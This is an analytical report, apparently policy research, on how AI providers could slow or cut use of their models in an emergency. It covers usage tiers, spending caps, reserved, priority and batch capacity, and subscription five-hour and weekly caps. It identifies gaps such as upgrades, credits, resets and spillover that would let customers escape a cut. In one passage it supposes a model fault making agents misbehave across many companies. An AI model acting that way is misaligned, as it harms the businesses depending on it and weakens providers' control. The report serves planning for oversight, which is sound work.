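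If a provider protected its highest tier in an emergency and slowed the rest, a rural hospital that had just started using triage software would lose most of its access, because the $60 it had paid so far would place it in a low tier at OpenAI or Google. An advertising agency that had spent thousands of dollars generating product descriptions would keep its access. Slowing the highest tier first would cut more use per customer, but it might slow a software company that serves hundreds of hospitals through one account.

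Tiers are not much better as a measure of trust. They make it harder for an attacker to open an account and immediately use a great deal, but $500 is little money to a criminal group and is enough to reach OpenAI's top tier. Google's 30-day requirement for Tier 3 would be a bigger obstacle to an attacker in a hurry, but not to a group that opened its accounts months earlier. Both companies also required less at the end of 2026 than about a year earlier, so a high tier is now weaker evidence that a customer can be trusted.

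Providers learn more about some customers outside the tier system. OpenAI warns that reaching a tier does not grant access to every model, and it gives its specialised cyber models only to approved organisations. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. On 23 June 2026, OpenAI also released a dashboard that shows blocked requests by "safety identifier", a label that customers can attach to a request to identify the end user. Records like these would be more useful than tiers for deciding whom to slow, but they cover only the customers who applied or who send the labels.

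In an emergency, usage tiers help a provider find the accounts that could use the most capacity and those with the least history. To spare vital users, the provider would need a separate list of them.

Automatic upgrades could also let customers escape an emergency cut. Suppose OpenAI cut the Astra limits of every tier by 90 per cent. Launch would fall from 4,000,000 tokens a minute to 400,000, and Grow from 40,000,000 to 4,000,000. A Launch customer would then need to buy no more than $400 of credits to move up to Grow and regain its old limit. A provider making an emergency cut by tier would therefore have to freeze upgrades at the same time.

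### Headroom

Many customers have headroom, so a lower limit affects only those whose use is above it, and total use falls by a smaller percentage than the limit does:

use after the cut = sum over all customers of min(current use, cut limit)

Take three invented customers, each with a limit of 10 million tokens a minute. The figures are in millions of tokens a minute.

| | Use before | Limit halved to 5 million | Limit cut by 90% to 1 million |
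|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Software company | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Data company | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 10.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Fall in total use | | 29% | 76% |

Halving the limit affects only the data company. To halve total use, the provider would have to cut the limit by 72.5 per cent, to 2.75 million. If an attacker had stolen the clinic's password and was using its account, even a 95 per cent cut would not slow them.

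Cutting a limit affects only customers who use more than the share that remains. A 50 per cent cut affects those using more than half of their limit, and a 90 per cent cut affects those using more than a tenth. In July 2026, Anthropic let customers request higher limits once they used half of their current ones, so halving its limits would not affect any customer who did not yet qualify to request an increase.

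The formula also assumes that customers don't change their behavior. Customers that move work to another model, cache more of their input or reserve less space for answers will use more than it predicts.

Few customers on the published tiers can run near their per-minute limit for more than a small part of the month before reaching their spending cap, unless OpenAI has approved a higher one, so large headroom is normal. On 24 October 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million new input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. A Build customer that sent only new input at its full rate of 1,000,000 tokens a minute would spend $10 a minute and reach its $500 cap after 50 minutes. A Launch customer would reach its cap after about two hours, and a Grow customer after a little over eight. Customers would reach their caps sooner with output, which costs five times as much, and later with cached input, which costs a tenth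 as much.

This makes cutting per-minute limits a less effective way to reduce total use. After a 90 per cent cut, the Grow customer could still spend its entire $200,000 on new input in about three and a half days. The cut would lower the customer's peak use but might not change its monthly total, so it would be much less useful against a slow attack than a fast one.

A provider could account for unused headroom by setting each customer's limit relative to its own recent use. Anthropic already has the data for this, since it shows customers charts of their hourly peak use against their limits. A 90 per cent cut from recent use would reduce the total in the example from 10.5 million tokens a minute to 1.05 million. It would also cut the clinic's use by 90 per cent, whereas a common limit of 1 million tokens a minute would not affect the clinic.

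### When a customer reaches its spending cap

At Anthropic, a customer that reaches its tier's monthly cap loses access to the API until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner. Until access returns, every request fails with a 429 error that gives no waiting time. OpenAI also refuses requests from an organisation that has reached its assigned monthly limit, and its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* directs the customer to options for an increase. Customers can add stricter caps of their own. Since 22 July 2026, OpenAI has let them set hard limits for the whole organisation or for one project, so a hospital could cap the project that writes discharge letters without capping the one used for triage.

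Providers could therefore use the caps they assign to cut off a customer's access. If a provider lowered a tier's cap below what a customer had already spent that month, its existing system would presumably refuse that customer's next requests. This would also stop use that per-minute limits don't cover. Batch jobs and cached input cost money, so they count toward the cap even where they are exempt from the per-minute limit, and one cap covers every model on the account.

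Lowering a cap is a crude way to throttle use, however, because access is either open or closed. The hospital would lose triage and letters together, unless its software could switch to another provider. The cutoff would also depend on the date. If a provider lowered a cap from $500 to $50, a customer spending $10 a day would lose access at once on the 20th of the month, but on the 3rd it could continue for about two more days. On the first of the next month it would get a new $50, whether or not the incident was over. Only a cap of zero, which is a suspension, would stop everyone at the same time.

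Spending is also a poor measure of danger. At OpenAI's September and October 2026 prices, $500 bought 50 million new input tokens on Astra or 5 billion on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. A campaign that could use the weaker model could therefore process a hundred times as many new input tokens for the same money.

Providers also enforce caps with some delay. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that enforcement of the limits customers set is not instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed them. Stephen and Babar put the delay at about ten minutes for the caps that Google's customers set on their projects.

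A provider's systems can also show different caps for the same account. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, an April 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that a live product had stopped generating images. Google's billing page put the account in Tier 2, with a $2,000 cap, while the rate-limit page still put it in Tier 1, with a $250 cap. The billing report showed $226.97 in spending that month, but requests were failing with a message that the account had exceeded its cap. This is one customer's report of one fault, but a provider that hurriedly lowered the caps for a whole tier could expect many similar faults.

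Anthropic sets no monthly cap for organisations in its Custom tier, so an emergency stop based on spending caps would restrict small and medium-sized customers while the heaviest users carried on. Other customers who reach their cap regain access as soon as they move to a higher tier, so Anthropic's staff would have to refuse upgrade requests for as long as the emergency lasted.

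## Reserved, priority and batch capacity

Some customers buy capacity in advance, some pay extra for faster responses, and some accept a long wait for a lower price. Providers apply different rules to each of these services, so an emergency cut to ordinary per-minute limits could leave much of this use unaffected.

### Capacity bought in advance

Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and other developers on its Foundry platform, holds reserved capacity for the customer even when no requests arrive.

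The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, Anthropic's *Service tiers* and Microsoft's documentation. Judging by the newest models they list, these documents date from between late April and late 2026.

| | What the customer buys | Term | Use above the purchase | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Scale Tier (models before GPT-5.6) | Tokens per minute on one version of a model | At least 30 days | Pay-as-you-go service | 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed |
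| OpenAI Reserved Tier (GPT-5.6 and later) | Dollars of use per minute on one model | Arranged with sales staff | Pay-as-you-go service | Availability at peak demand |
| Anthropic Priority Tier (existing customers only) | Input and output tokens per minute on one version of a model | 1, 3, 6 or 12 months | Standard service | 99.5% uptime target |
| Microsoft provisioned throughput | Units of processing capacity | By the hour, with discounts for one month or one year | Refusal, or standard service if the customer has set it up | A minimum speed for each model |

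OpenAI sells both of its tiers only to enterprise customers. The smallest Scale Tier purchase for GPT-5.5 is 50,000 tokens a minute at $750 a day, or $22,500 over the minimum term.

Anthropic still offered Priority Tier in August 2025 but no longer sells it. Existing commitments do not cover several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Customers of those models get best-effort standard service unless they have negotiated something else.

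Google Cloud and Amazon also sell provisioned throughput. The AWS guidance *GENOPS02-BP03 Implement solutions to mitigate the risk of system overload* describes it as one way for some customers to raise their throughput.

In May 2026 OpenAI also began selling "Guaranteed Capacity" for one, two or three years, with larger discounts for longer terms, according to Quartz (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* reported that the order form let customers choose upward of 1 billion tokens a minute. That is 25 times what OpenAI's highest published tier allowed on GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. The form shows that OpenAI was prepared to sell at that scale, but not that anyone bought that much.

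### From units to tokens per minute

Microsoft's unit is the provisioned throughput unit, or PTU. The number of tokens that a PTU can handle depends on the model and on the mix of input and output, because writing an answer takes more processing than reading a prompt. Microsoft therefore converts all use into an equivalent number of input tokens:

normalized tokens = new input tokens + (output weight × output tokens)

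For GPT-5.2, one PTU handles 3,400 normalized tokens a minute, and each output token counts as eight. A hospital group with 100 PTUs would have 340,000 normalized tokens a minute. If a discharge letter takes 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it counts as 1,000 + 8 × 500 = 5,000 normalized tokens. The group could then produce 68 letters a minute, using 68,000 input tokens and 34,000 output tokens.

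The same 100 PTUs would produce only 30 letters a minute on GPT-5.5, where a PTU handles 1,200 normalized tokens a minute and each output token counts as six. Microsoft's PTU quota applies to any model that supports the service, so if Microsoft restricted one model in an emergency, customers could set up their PTUs on another wherever Microsoft had spare capacity.

Microsoft does not count input read from the cache. A coding agent on GPT-5.2 might read 50,000 tokens at each step, 95 per cent of them cached, and write 300. Each step would count as 2,500 + 8 × 300 = 4,900 tokens, so the hospital group's 100 PTUs would support about 69 steps a minute, enough for about 35 agents that each take a step every 30 seconds. Together the agents would read about 3.5 million tokens a minute, compared with 68,000 for the letters, but Microsoft would count the two workloads as nearly equal.

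Anthropic counts each token read from the cache as a tenth of a token against Priority Tier capacity, but does not count it against ordinary limits. Caching would therefore help customers less in offsetting a cut to priority capacity than a cut to ordinary limits.

OpenAI's Reserved Tier measures capacity in dollars per minute, so each type of token counts in proportion to its price. At the GPT-6 Astra prices of 24 October 2026, a reservation of $2 a minute would cover 200,000 new input tokens, 2,000,000 cached input tokens or 40,000 output tokens. According to OpenAI, a customer that uses $2.75 in one minute pays normal rates for the extra $0.75, so the reservation guarantees a minimum capacity but does not cap usage.

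### What a cut to ordinary limits would miss

OpenAI adds reserved throughput to the customer's ordinary rate limit. If a provider with this rule cut only the ordinary limit, the customer would keep the reserved part in full:

limit after the cut = reserved throughput + ordinary limit × (1 − cut)

If a provider cut ordinary limits by 90 per cent but left reserved capacity unchanged, a customer with an ordinary limit of 4,000,000 tokens a minute and another 1,000,000 reserved would go from 5,000,000 to 1,400,000, a fall of 72 per cent. The customer might then buy more reserved capacity. According to OpenAI's *API Platform*, a help page for existing Scale Tier customers, authorised staff can add units through the company's account, and changes take effect almost instantly. A provider would need to stop these sales during an emergency and freeze upgrades between usage tiers.

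Overflow would create a similar problem if OpenAI or Anthropic reduced only the reserved throughput. The excess requests would go to the standard service, which would accept them up to the customer's ordinary limit.

Microsoft normally refuses requests that exceed a customer's provisioned capacity, but customers can turn on spillover, which Microsoft's *Manage traffic with spillover for provisioned deployments* describes. When the provisioned deployment returns an error because it is full, Microsoft sends the request to a standard deployment of the same model and version. If the standard deployment fails too, Microsoft returns the original error with a header giving the second error code. Microsoft recommends spillover for all global and data-zone provisioned deployments, which may process requests in more than one region. An emergency cut would therefore have to cover both provisioned and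 standard deployments.

Spillover could also help customers protect their most important work, because they can allow it for some requests and not others. The hospital group could let triage requests spill over while discharge letters wait for provisioned capacity.

If Microsoft cut the number of PTUs a customer may deploy, existing deployments would presumably keep running, because Microsoft allocates capacity when the customer creates a deployment and holds it until the deployment ends. Shrinking the deployments would release capacity to other customers, and Microsoft does not guarantee that it will be available again later. It would be safer to leave the capacity allocated and refuse some requests, so that the hospital group could use all of it again when the emergency ended.

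### Priority and low-priority processing

Priority processing gives customers faster and more consistent answers for a higher price per token, with no volume commitment. OpenAI renamed its version Fast mode on 30 July 2026. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* listed a price of $20 per million new input tokens on GPT-6 Astra, twice the standard price on 24 October.

OpenAI counts Fast mode use toward the same rate limits as its other services, so a cut to those limits would also cover Fast mode. Anthropic's fast mode has separate rate limits and ramp limits. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic had default fast mode limits for Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If it cut only the standard limits, customers willing to pay more could move work to fast mode. OpenAI also sells Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its Fast mode rules on rate limits do not cover Ultrafast,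 so OpenAI's engineers would need to check that an emergency cut applied to it.

Providers can already downgrade a priority request without refusing it. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the company may, in rare cases, send some requests to standard processing if Fast mode is performing poorly and the customer's traffic is growing too quickly. Microsoft had a similar rule when its priority service was in preview, with a threshold of 50 per cent growth in tokens per minute in less than 15 minutes. Downgrading would do little to contain a danger, because the customer still gets an answer, but it could free capacity for other urgent requests.

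The priority label also gives the provider information that usage tiers lack, because customers usually know better than the provider which of their requests can wait. Microsoft promotes the service as a way to separate interactive applications from background work, and names the software company Adobe and the legal AI company Harvey among its users. However, the label shows only that a customer was willing to pay, and a criminal group could also pay double.

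OpenAI offers Flex processing, a cheaper service with lower priority. Finout's *Navigating OpenAI’s Pricing Tiers*, from a company that sells tools for managing cloud costs, puts the discount at about 50 per cent and warns that requests may queue or fail when the service is busy. Flex customers have already accepted delays and failed requests, so Flex would be one of the easiest services to slow in an emergency.

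Engineers routinely sort work by importance. AWS recommends that customers running their own models on its machines use a system that slows development tasks and gives production work priority. Providers could use existing methods to rank work, but they would need to agree on which work matters most.

### Batch jobs as work that can wait

Batch customers may wait up to a day for their answers. Microsoft discounts batch work by up to 50 per cent and makes no commitment on how quickly it will answer. Anthropic recommends batch processing for work that can wait. Providers therefore already have a queue of work that they could delay for several hours without breaking a promise.

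Pausing the queue would also cause less disruption than refusing live requests. At Anthropic, a request stays in the queue until the model has successfully processed it, so customers would not have to resend their work after a pause. During the pause, a provider could examine suspicious jobs before any model processed them.

An emergency cut to live limits would not stop batch requests, because batch limits are separate. The effect could be large for harms that depend on volume. On 1 December 2026, a customer in Anthropic's highest standard class could have 500,000 batch requests waiting, so a single account could queue that many misleading articles at one per request.

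Pausing batches would do much less against automated hacking. An agent usually needs the answer to one step before it can choose the next, and in batch mode it could wait hours for each answer, so attackers in a hurry would use the live service.

A pause would also free chips, and on a shared platform other customers' live requests might take them. Total use would then fall by less than the amount of work paused. If the provider wanted to reduce all use of a model, it would have to leave the freed chips idle or also lower live limits. If it only wanted to keep serving hospitals while it withdrew some machines for investigation, it could let the hospitals' requests use the freed chips.

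Paused batch jobs would still need to run after the emergency ended. Anthropic does not apply ramp limits to batches, so it would need to release the backlog gradually to avoid overloading the service. If a pause lasted longer than a day, a provider would have to extend the deadline or tell customers that some jobs would not finish.

### What providers promise

Microsoft makes no latency commitment for standard or batch deployments. Finout describes OpenAI's standard service as best effort, with no service-level agreement (SLA), the part of a contract that sets a measurable standard such as minimum availability.

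OpenAI commits to 99.9 per cent uptime for Scale Tier and Fast mode, and Anthropic targets 99.5 per cent for Priority Tier. Over a 30-day month, that allows OpenAI about 43 minutes of downtime and Anthropic 3.6 hours. Shutting out these customers for an afternoon in an emergency would exceed OpenAI's allowance and might exceed Anthropic's. Whether a partial cut would count as downtime depends on how the contract treats requests refused because of a limit.

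The speed commitments are looser. For GPT-5.5 on Scale Tier, OpenAI commits to more than 50 tokens a second for the median request in 99 per cent of five-minute periods. If it assesses this over a 30-day month, it could miss the target in 86 of 8,640 periods, or about seven hours, without breaking the commitment.

OpenAI commits to uptime but not to speed in Fast mode for its GPT-6 models. It could therefore make its most capable models generate output more slowly without breaking a published Fast mode commitment. This would slow an agent that works step by step, because it has to wait for each answer. It would have less effect on an operator who could run twice as many agents at half the speed.

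The usual remedy for a breach is a service credit, which reduces the customer's bill. OpenAI says eligible enterprise agreements may provide credits when it misses latency targets. At the Scale Tier price for GPT-5.5, even a full refund for a day would cost OpenAI only $750 for each unit of 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer with 20 units would get back $15,000, which might be far less than a hospital group would lose if triage stopped working. If credits were the only remedy, their cost would be unlikely to stop a provider from breaking an uptime commitment when it believed the danger was serious. Losing customers and being sued over other parts of the contract could cost it more.

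Published descriptions of these services cover uptime in much more detail than the provider's right to cut service. Cloud contracts commonly let the seller suspend service to deal with a security threat or comply with the law. A narrow clause might apply only when the customer has caused the threat or broken the rules. Anthropic's escalation is similarly narrow, since it applies to customers who break its usage policy.

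An emergency slowdown would need broader contract wording that let the provider reduce a hospital's service because the model was dangerous in someone else's hands, even if the hospital had done nothing wrong. Ideally, the contract would allow partial cuts as well as full suspension, and specify whether they counted against the uptime commitment. Without such wording, a provider might hesitate to reduce reserved capacity at all, or might suspend the service completely because its right to do so was clearer. Large customers often negotiate their own agreements, so the provider's rights may differ between customers who use the same model.

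A legal order might override these promises. OpenAI makes the regional availability of Fast mode depend on local law, so customers have some warning that the law can limit what they have bought.

### Whom reserved capacity protects

There is a good case for sparing reserved capacity in an emergency. Companies tend to reserve capacity for work they need every day, and Microsoft recommends it for "mission-critical" workloads. A hospital that had bought enough for triage could carry on while the provider cut the shared service, and nobody would have to assess the hospital's importance during the incident. Sparing reservations would also let providers keep their strongest promises.

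But a reservation, like a high usage tier, depends mainly on what the customer can pay. A small clinic could hardly justify $22,500 a month for a service it used a few times an hour, even if those uses were vital.

Reserved capacity may also serve the kind of use that a provider most wants to slow. OpenAI designed Guaranteed Capacity to support agents and long-running workflows as well as other products, according to Quartz. Agents also benefit especially from Microsoft's rule that cached input uses no PTU capacity. If a model fault caused agents to misbehave across many companies, or an attacker took over a large customer's account, exempting reserved capacity from throttling could leave the largest groups of agents running at full speed.

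A blanket exemption therefore seems unwise. Reservations would be more useful for protecting users the provider has already identified as essential. Before an emergency, a provider could set aside a small amount of capacity for a clinic's triage system, even if the clinic could not pay for it. During the emergency, it could cut other reservations along with the shared service.

The effect of an exemption for reserved capacity depends on the share of use that runs on it, and no provider appears to publish that figure. Quartz reports that OpenAI planned to sell Guaranteed Capacity until the current allocation ran out, but does not give the size of the allocation. It also reports that OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, which does not show how much customers had reserved.

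A 90 per cent cut that exempted reserved capacity would reduce a provider's total use by 72 per cent if reservations made up a fifth of that use, by 45 per cent if they made up half, and by 18 per cent if they made up four fifths. Each provider could calculate its own figure from billing records before an emergency, but a government planning a slowdown would have to ask providers for it.

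## Weekly and five-hour caps on subscriptions

Subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have five-hour and weekly usage allowances. An emergency cut to the API's per-minute limits would not change these, so to slow subscribers a provider would have to cut the allowances as well.

### How the caps work

In its help for government customers, Anthropic explains that the five-hour window limits short bursts and the seven-day window limits use across a whole week. Both run at the same time, so a subscriber can use only the smaller of the two remaining amounts:

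available use = min(unspent five-hour allowance, unspent weekly allowance)

Claude's rolling five-hour window opens with a subscriber's first message and resets five hours later, according to an unofficial guide on longform.social. The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* (version of 13 November 2026).

The table shows the caps in late 2026. It draws on help pages from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, and on later press reports of changes.

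| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-hour limit | Yes, except on verified accounts on Ultra, the plan above Max | Yes on Plus; not on Pro as of 25 August | Yes, but users say it stopped being a hard cap on AI Ultra on 1 December |
| Weekly cap | Yes, across all models | Yes | Yes |
| Costliest models | Separate weekly cap for Claude Fable on Max and Ultra | Use the shared allowance faster | Use the shared allowance faster |
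| Beyond the cap | Paid credits | Paid credits | Smaller models, and paid credits in some products |

Anthropic counts use of its chat product and its coding agent, Claude Code, toward the same limits. Since December, OpenAI has also used one allowance for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, though "Instant" conversations do not count toward it.

Google gives AI Pro subscribers four times its standard limits, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that the $100 and $200 a month AI Ultra plans allow 5 and 20 times as much as Pro. The $200 plan therefore has 80 times the standard limits. If Google cut every plan by 90 per cent, a subscriber on that plan would still have eight times what a free user had before the cut.

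### A record of changes

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced temporary limits on image generation in ChatGPT because demand was overloading the company's chips. A year later Google was warning Gemini users that image limits might change frequently because of high demand. Google also said that any limit might change without notice and that people without a Pro or Ultra plan might be restricted first.

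The table lists the main changes since then. "Notice" is the time between the announcement and the change taking effect.

| Took effect | Change | Notice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Anthropic adds weekly caps to Claude's five-hour limits | About a month | Capacity, shared and resold accounts, constant background use |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic doubles Claude Code's five-hour limits and ends peak-hour cuts | None | New computing capacity |
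| 20 May 2026 | Google replaces daily prompt limits with five-hour and weekly limits | One day | Complex prompts use more computing |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic lets subscribers spend up to half their weekly cap on Fable 5 | One day | Uncertain demand and capacity |
| 12 July 2026 | OpenAI lifts its five-hour limits | None | None |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI restores five-hour limits for Plus | One day | Managing computing capacity |
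| 14 September 2026 | Anthropic lowers Claude Code's weekly limits by 17% | At least 16 days | None |
| 9 October 2026 | Google restricts free users to its fastest, simplest model | About a week | None |
| December 2026 | OpenAI merges the ChatGPT and Codex allowances | About a month | Moving agent features into ChatGPT |
| 1 December 2026 | Google reportedly cuts AI Ultra's weekly allowances by 40% | None | None |

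Anthropic announced its first weekly caps in an email that a forum user copied into *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. The company complained that some subscribers were running Claude around the clock in the background, and said it expected most users to notice no difference. Companies rarely publish the share of subscribers a change affects, so such assurances are hard to check. *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, an unofficial history by pforret, however, collects complaints from autumn 2025 that Pro users were getting six to eight hours of use a week instead of the 40 to 80 they expected.

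Anthropic had also varied the five-hour limit with demand. Sawers (2025), in *Why Claude Code is capping power users*, reported that the limit tightened at peak times. In 2026, according to longform.social, subscribers' allowances ran out faster from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)* dates the end of this practice to 6 May, when Anthropic gained new computing capacity. These are weak sources for the details, but the practice is the closest precedent in the record for emergency throttling, because Anthropic slowed subscribers for a few hours a day without shutting anyone out of the service.

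A week after ending the peak-hour cuts, Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* gave 19 July as the end date, and its later *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* gave 31 August. Anthropic then announced that a permanent 25 per cent increase would replace the temporary one on 14 September. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini 2026) reported this as a rise, while the blogger Manton Reece called it bad news. If the standard limit was 100, subscribers had 150 over the summer and 125 afterwards, so the change was both a rise from the standard limit and the 17 per cent reduction from the summer limit that Anthropic acknowledged in the notice Reece (2026) quoted.

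OpenAI's five-hour limit shows how quickly a provider can tighten a cap. The company lifted it for Plus, Business and Pro plans on 12 July, when it counted 6 million active users of its agent products. Six weeks later, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, it told Plus subscribers in the evening that the limit would return the next day. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to manage its computing resources and keep weekly allowances generous.

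Google also gave subscribers only a day's notice in May. Its reminder email, which a user posted in *Usage limits in gemini ai pro*, described changes "starting today". In December, nobody outside Google could be sure what had changed. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* that one subscriber measured the weekly allowance on the larger Ultra plan before and after 1 December and found that it fell from about 2,200 units to about 1,300. This is one person's measurement, and TechRadar had asked Google for an explanation.

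Companies have also backed down after subscribers complained. About a week after its May change, Google capped how much of the allowance a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* reported that OpenAI dropped a planned cut to its $200 Pro plan after complaints. A provider that throttled subscribers in an emergency could expect similar pressure to lift the limits early, especially if it could not explain the danger.

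Providers often change consumer limits, sometimes overnight, citing capacity and cost. Their terms allow this. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to add weekly, monthly or model-specific caps to the Max plan "at our discretion" and does not guarantee uninterrupted service. The overnight changes and the terms are good evidence that a provider could cut subscribers' use within a day, but no company in the record did so to contain a danger.

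### Half the weekly cap for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and announced on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the model would return the next day. Subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could use up to half of their weekly limit on it through 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits to use it. Anthropic moved the end date to 12 July and, on that day, to 19 July. Willison (2026) recalled that Anthropic had wanted to see demand and available computing capacity before committing itself. He thought it was losing users to OpenAI because they could not tell how long they would have Fable.

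The half-share rule capped Fable use within the weekly allowance. With an allowance of 100 units, a subscriber could use 50 on Fable and 50 on other models, or all 100 on other models. If Anthropic had lowered the share from a half to a twentieth, the heaviest Fable users would have lost 90 per cent of their Fable use but kept the same total allowance. Like a cut to one model's API limit, this would be a suitable response to a fault in Fable alone, but not to an attacker who could switch to Claude Opus.

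When the offer ended, Anthropic made Fable a standard part of Max, Ultra and premium business seats, according to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*. By November, Max had a separate weekly cap for Fable. Pro subscribers can use Fable only by buying credits, so lowering their weekly cap would not reduce their use of it.

### Why a weekly cap acts slowly

A weekly cap limits total use but not how quickly it happens. Someone who has barely used a model since the last reset can use up most of a week's allowance in the first day of an emergency, and the five-hour limit slows them down.

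How much a five-hour cap slows subscribers depends on its size relative to the weekly cap. In *Codex – Usage after the limit reset update*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, a Plus subscriber reported that one prompt had used 25 per cent of the five-hour limit and 7 per cent of the weekly one. A full five-hour allowance would then be 28 per cent of the weekly allowance. TechRadar's report on Google's plans suggests a similar ratio, since their five-hour cap had stopped users from spending more than 20 to 30 per cent of the weekly allowance on one task.

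Suppose a subscriber has a weekly allowance of 100 units and a five-hour allowance of 28, has used nothing yet, and runs agents day and night. The table shows the most this subscriber could use after different cuts.

| Cut | First five hours | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Weekly cap halved | 28 | 50 | 50 |
| Five-hour limit halved | 14 | 70 | 100 |
| Weekly cap cut by 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
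| Five-hour limit cut by 90% | 3 | 14 | 95 |
| Both cut by 90% | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Halving the weekly cap changes nothing in the first five hours. Cutting it by 90 per cent helps, but the subscriber can still use the remaining 10 units at once. A 90 per cent cut to the five-hour limit holds the subscriber to about 3 units in the same period, but an agent that never stops can still use nearly the whole weekly allowance in small portions. A provider should therefore cut the five-hour limit first, and lower the weekly cap too if the incident might last more than a day.

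Lowering the weekly cap would also affect subscribers unevenly. If a provider halved it, a subscriber who had already used more than half the original cap would lose access until the next reset, while one who had used none would notice no change at first. If Anthropic spreads its reset times evenly over the week, about a seventh of accounts would receive a new allowance on each day of the emergency.

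The five-hour limit is also too slow if the danger unfolds in minutes. In TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, from about 1 December, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber described using a quarter of the five-hour allowance in seven minutes while analysing files. At that pace the whole allowance would last 28 minutes. A subscriber near the end of a window could use what was left, then start a new allowance as soon as the window reset. To contain a fast attack, a provider would need to cut unused allowances immediately or limit how many requests a subscriber could run at once.

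Many of the heaviest users may have no firm five-hour limit. Anthropic exempts verified Ultra accounts, OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers when it restored the limit in August, and users say that Google's limit on AI Ultra now only spreads out the load on its machines. A provider might have to switch on a five-hour limit for these subscribers during an emergency. OpenAI's August change suggests this could take a day or less if the provider's systems already include the limit.

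Lighter users often reach the five-hour limit before the weekly one. In OpenAI's *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, one subscriber complained that a customer could have more than 80 per cent of the weekly allowance left and still be unable to work. A deep cut to the five-hour limit would therefore also stop people who run one long agent task a few times a month.

### Changing how fast a task uses the allowance

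A provider can also leave both caps unchanged and make each task use more of the allowance. In December TechRadar reported that under OpenAI's new rules, GPT-6.2 could use up an allowance as much as 40 per cent faster. At that rate, the same allowance covers 29 per cent less work. A step on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon already uses about six times as much as a step on Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

In an emergency, deducting more units per task would avoid some of the unevenness of lowering the cap. If a provider doubled the deduction for every task, a subscriber who had used 60 of 100 units would still have 40, enough for 20 units' worth of work at the old rate, instead of losing access as they could under a lower cap. A subscriber who had used nothing could do half as much in the first five hours, because the five-hour and weekly allowances would both run out twice as fast. The provider could also raise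 the deduction for only one model.

However, subscribers would find it hard to see what had happened, because their caps would look the same while their work stopped sooner. Google's and OpenAI's customers were complaining about this in December. A provider that used this method would need to tell its subscribers.

### Credits, upgrades and resets

Paid credits would let many subscribers continue after an emergency cut. Anthropic charges for this extra usage at standard API prices until the subscriber reaches a monthly spending limit or the balance runs out. A criminal group with money could continue at full speed, while a student who depended on the flat fee would have to stop. Google moves people to smaller models when they reach a cap, as 9to5Google's *Gemini app now has compute-based usage limits* described in May. That approach would be safer if the danger came from the largest models.

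As with API tiers, a provider would have to freeze upgrades during an emergency throttle. Anthropic applies a new plan's limits immediately, so a Pro subscriber whose allowance had fallen by 80 per cent could otherwise get the old amount back by paying $100 a month for Max. Max also includes monthly API credits, which subscribers could spend outside the subscription caps.

Some subscribers can reset their usage limits on demand. OpenAI lets people save certain resets for later and sells immediate ones to selected Plus and Pro accounts. Anthropic gives some subscribers resets that fully restore the five-hour or weekly limit. A provider would have to suspend resets during an emergency, or a subscriber with a saved one could start again with a full allowance.

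OpenAI can also apply free resets to accounts it selects, without any action by the subscribers. After a false alarm, a provider could use such a reset to restore the usage that subscribers lost in the cut.

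## Who controls each limit, and which AI use has none

An AI provider can lower only the limits it controls. When a customer buys a model through a cloud host, the host may control the limits. Some of the heaviest use of AI models does not come from customers, so customer limits do not apply to it.

### Claude on Amazon's cloud

Claude is a useful example because Anthropic sells it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own API. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude in two ways.

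AWS runs the models on Amazon Bedrock and keeps a separate deployment account for each model developer in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). According to AWS's *Data protection* (version of 3 June 2026), AWS copies the developer's software into these accounts and gives the developer no access to them. Anthropic, one of these developers, therefore cannot lower a Bedrock customer's limits or read the customer's requests. In an emergency, it would have to ask AWS.

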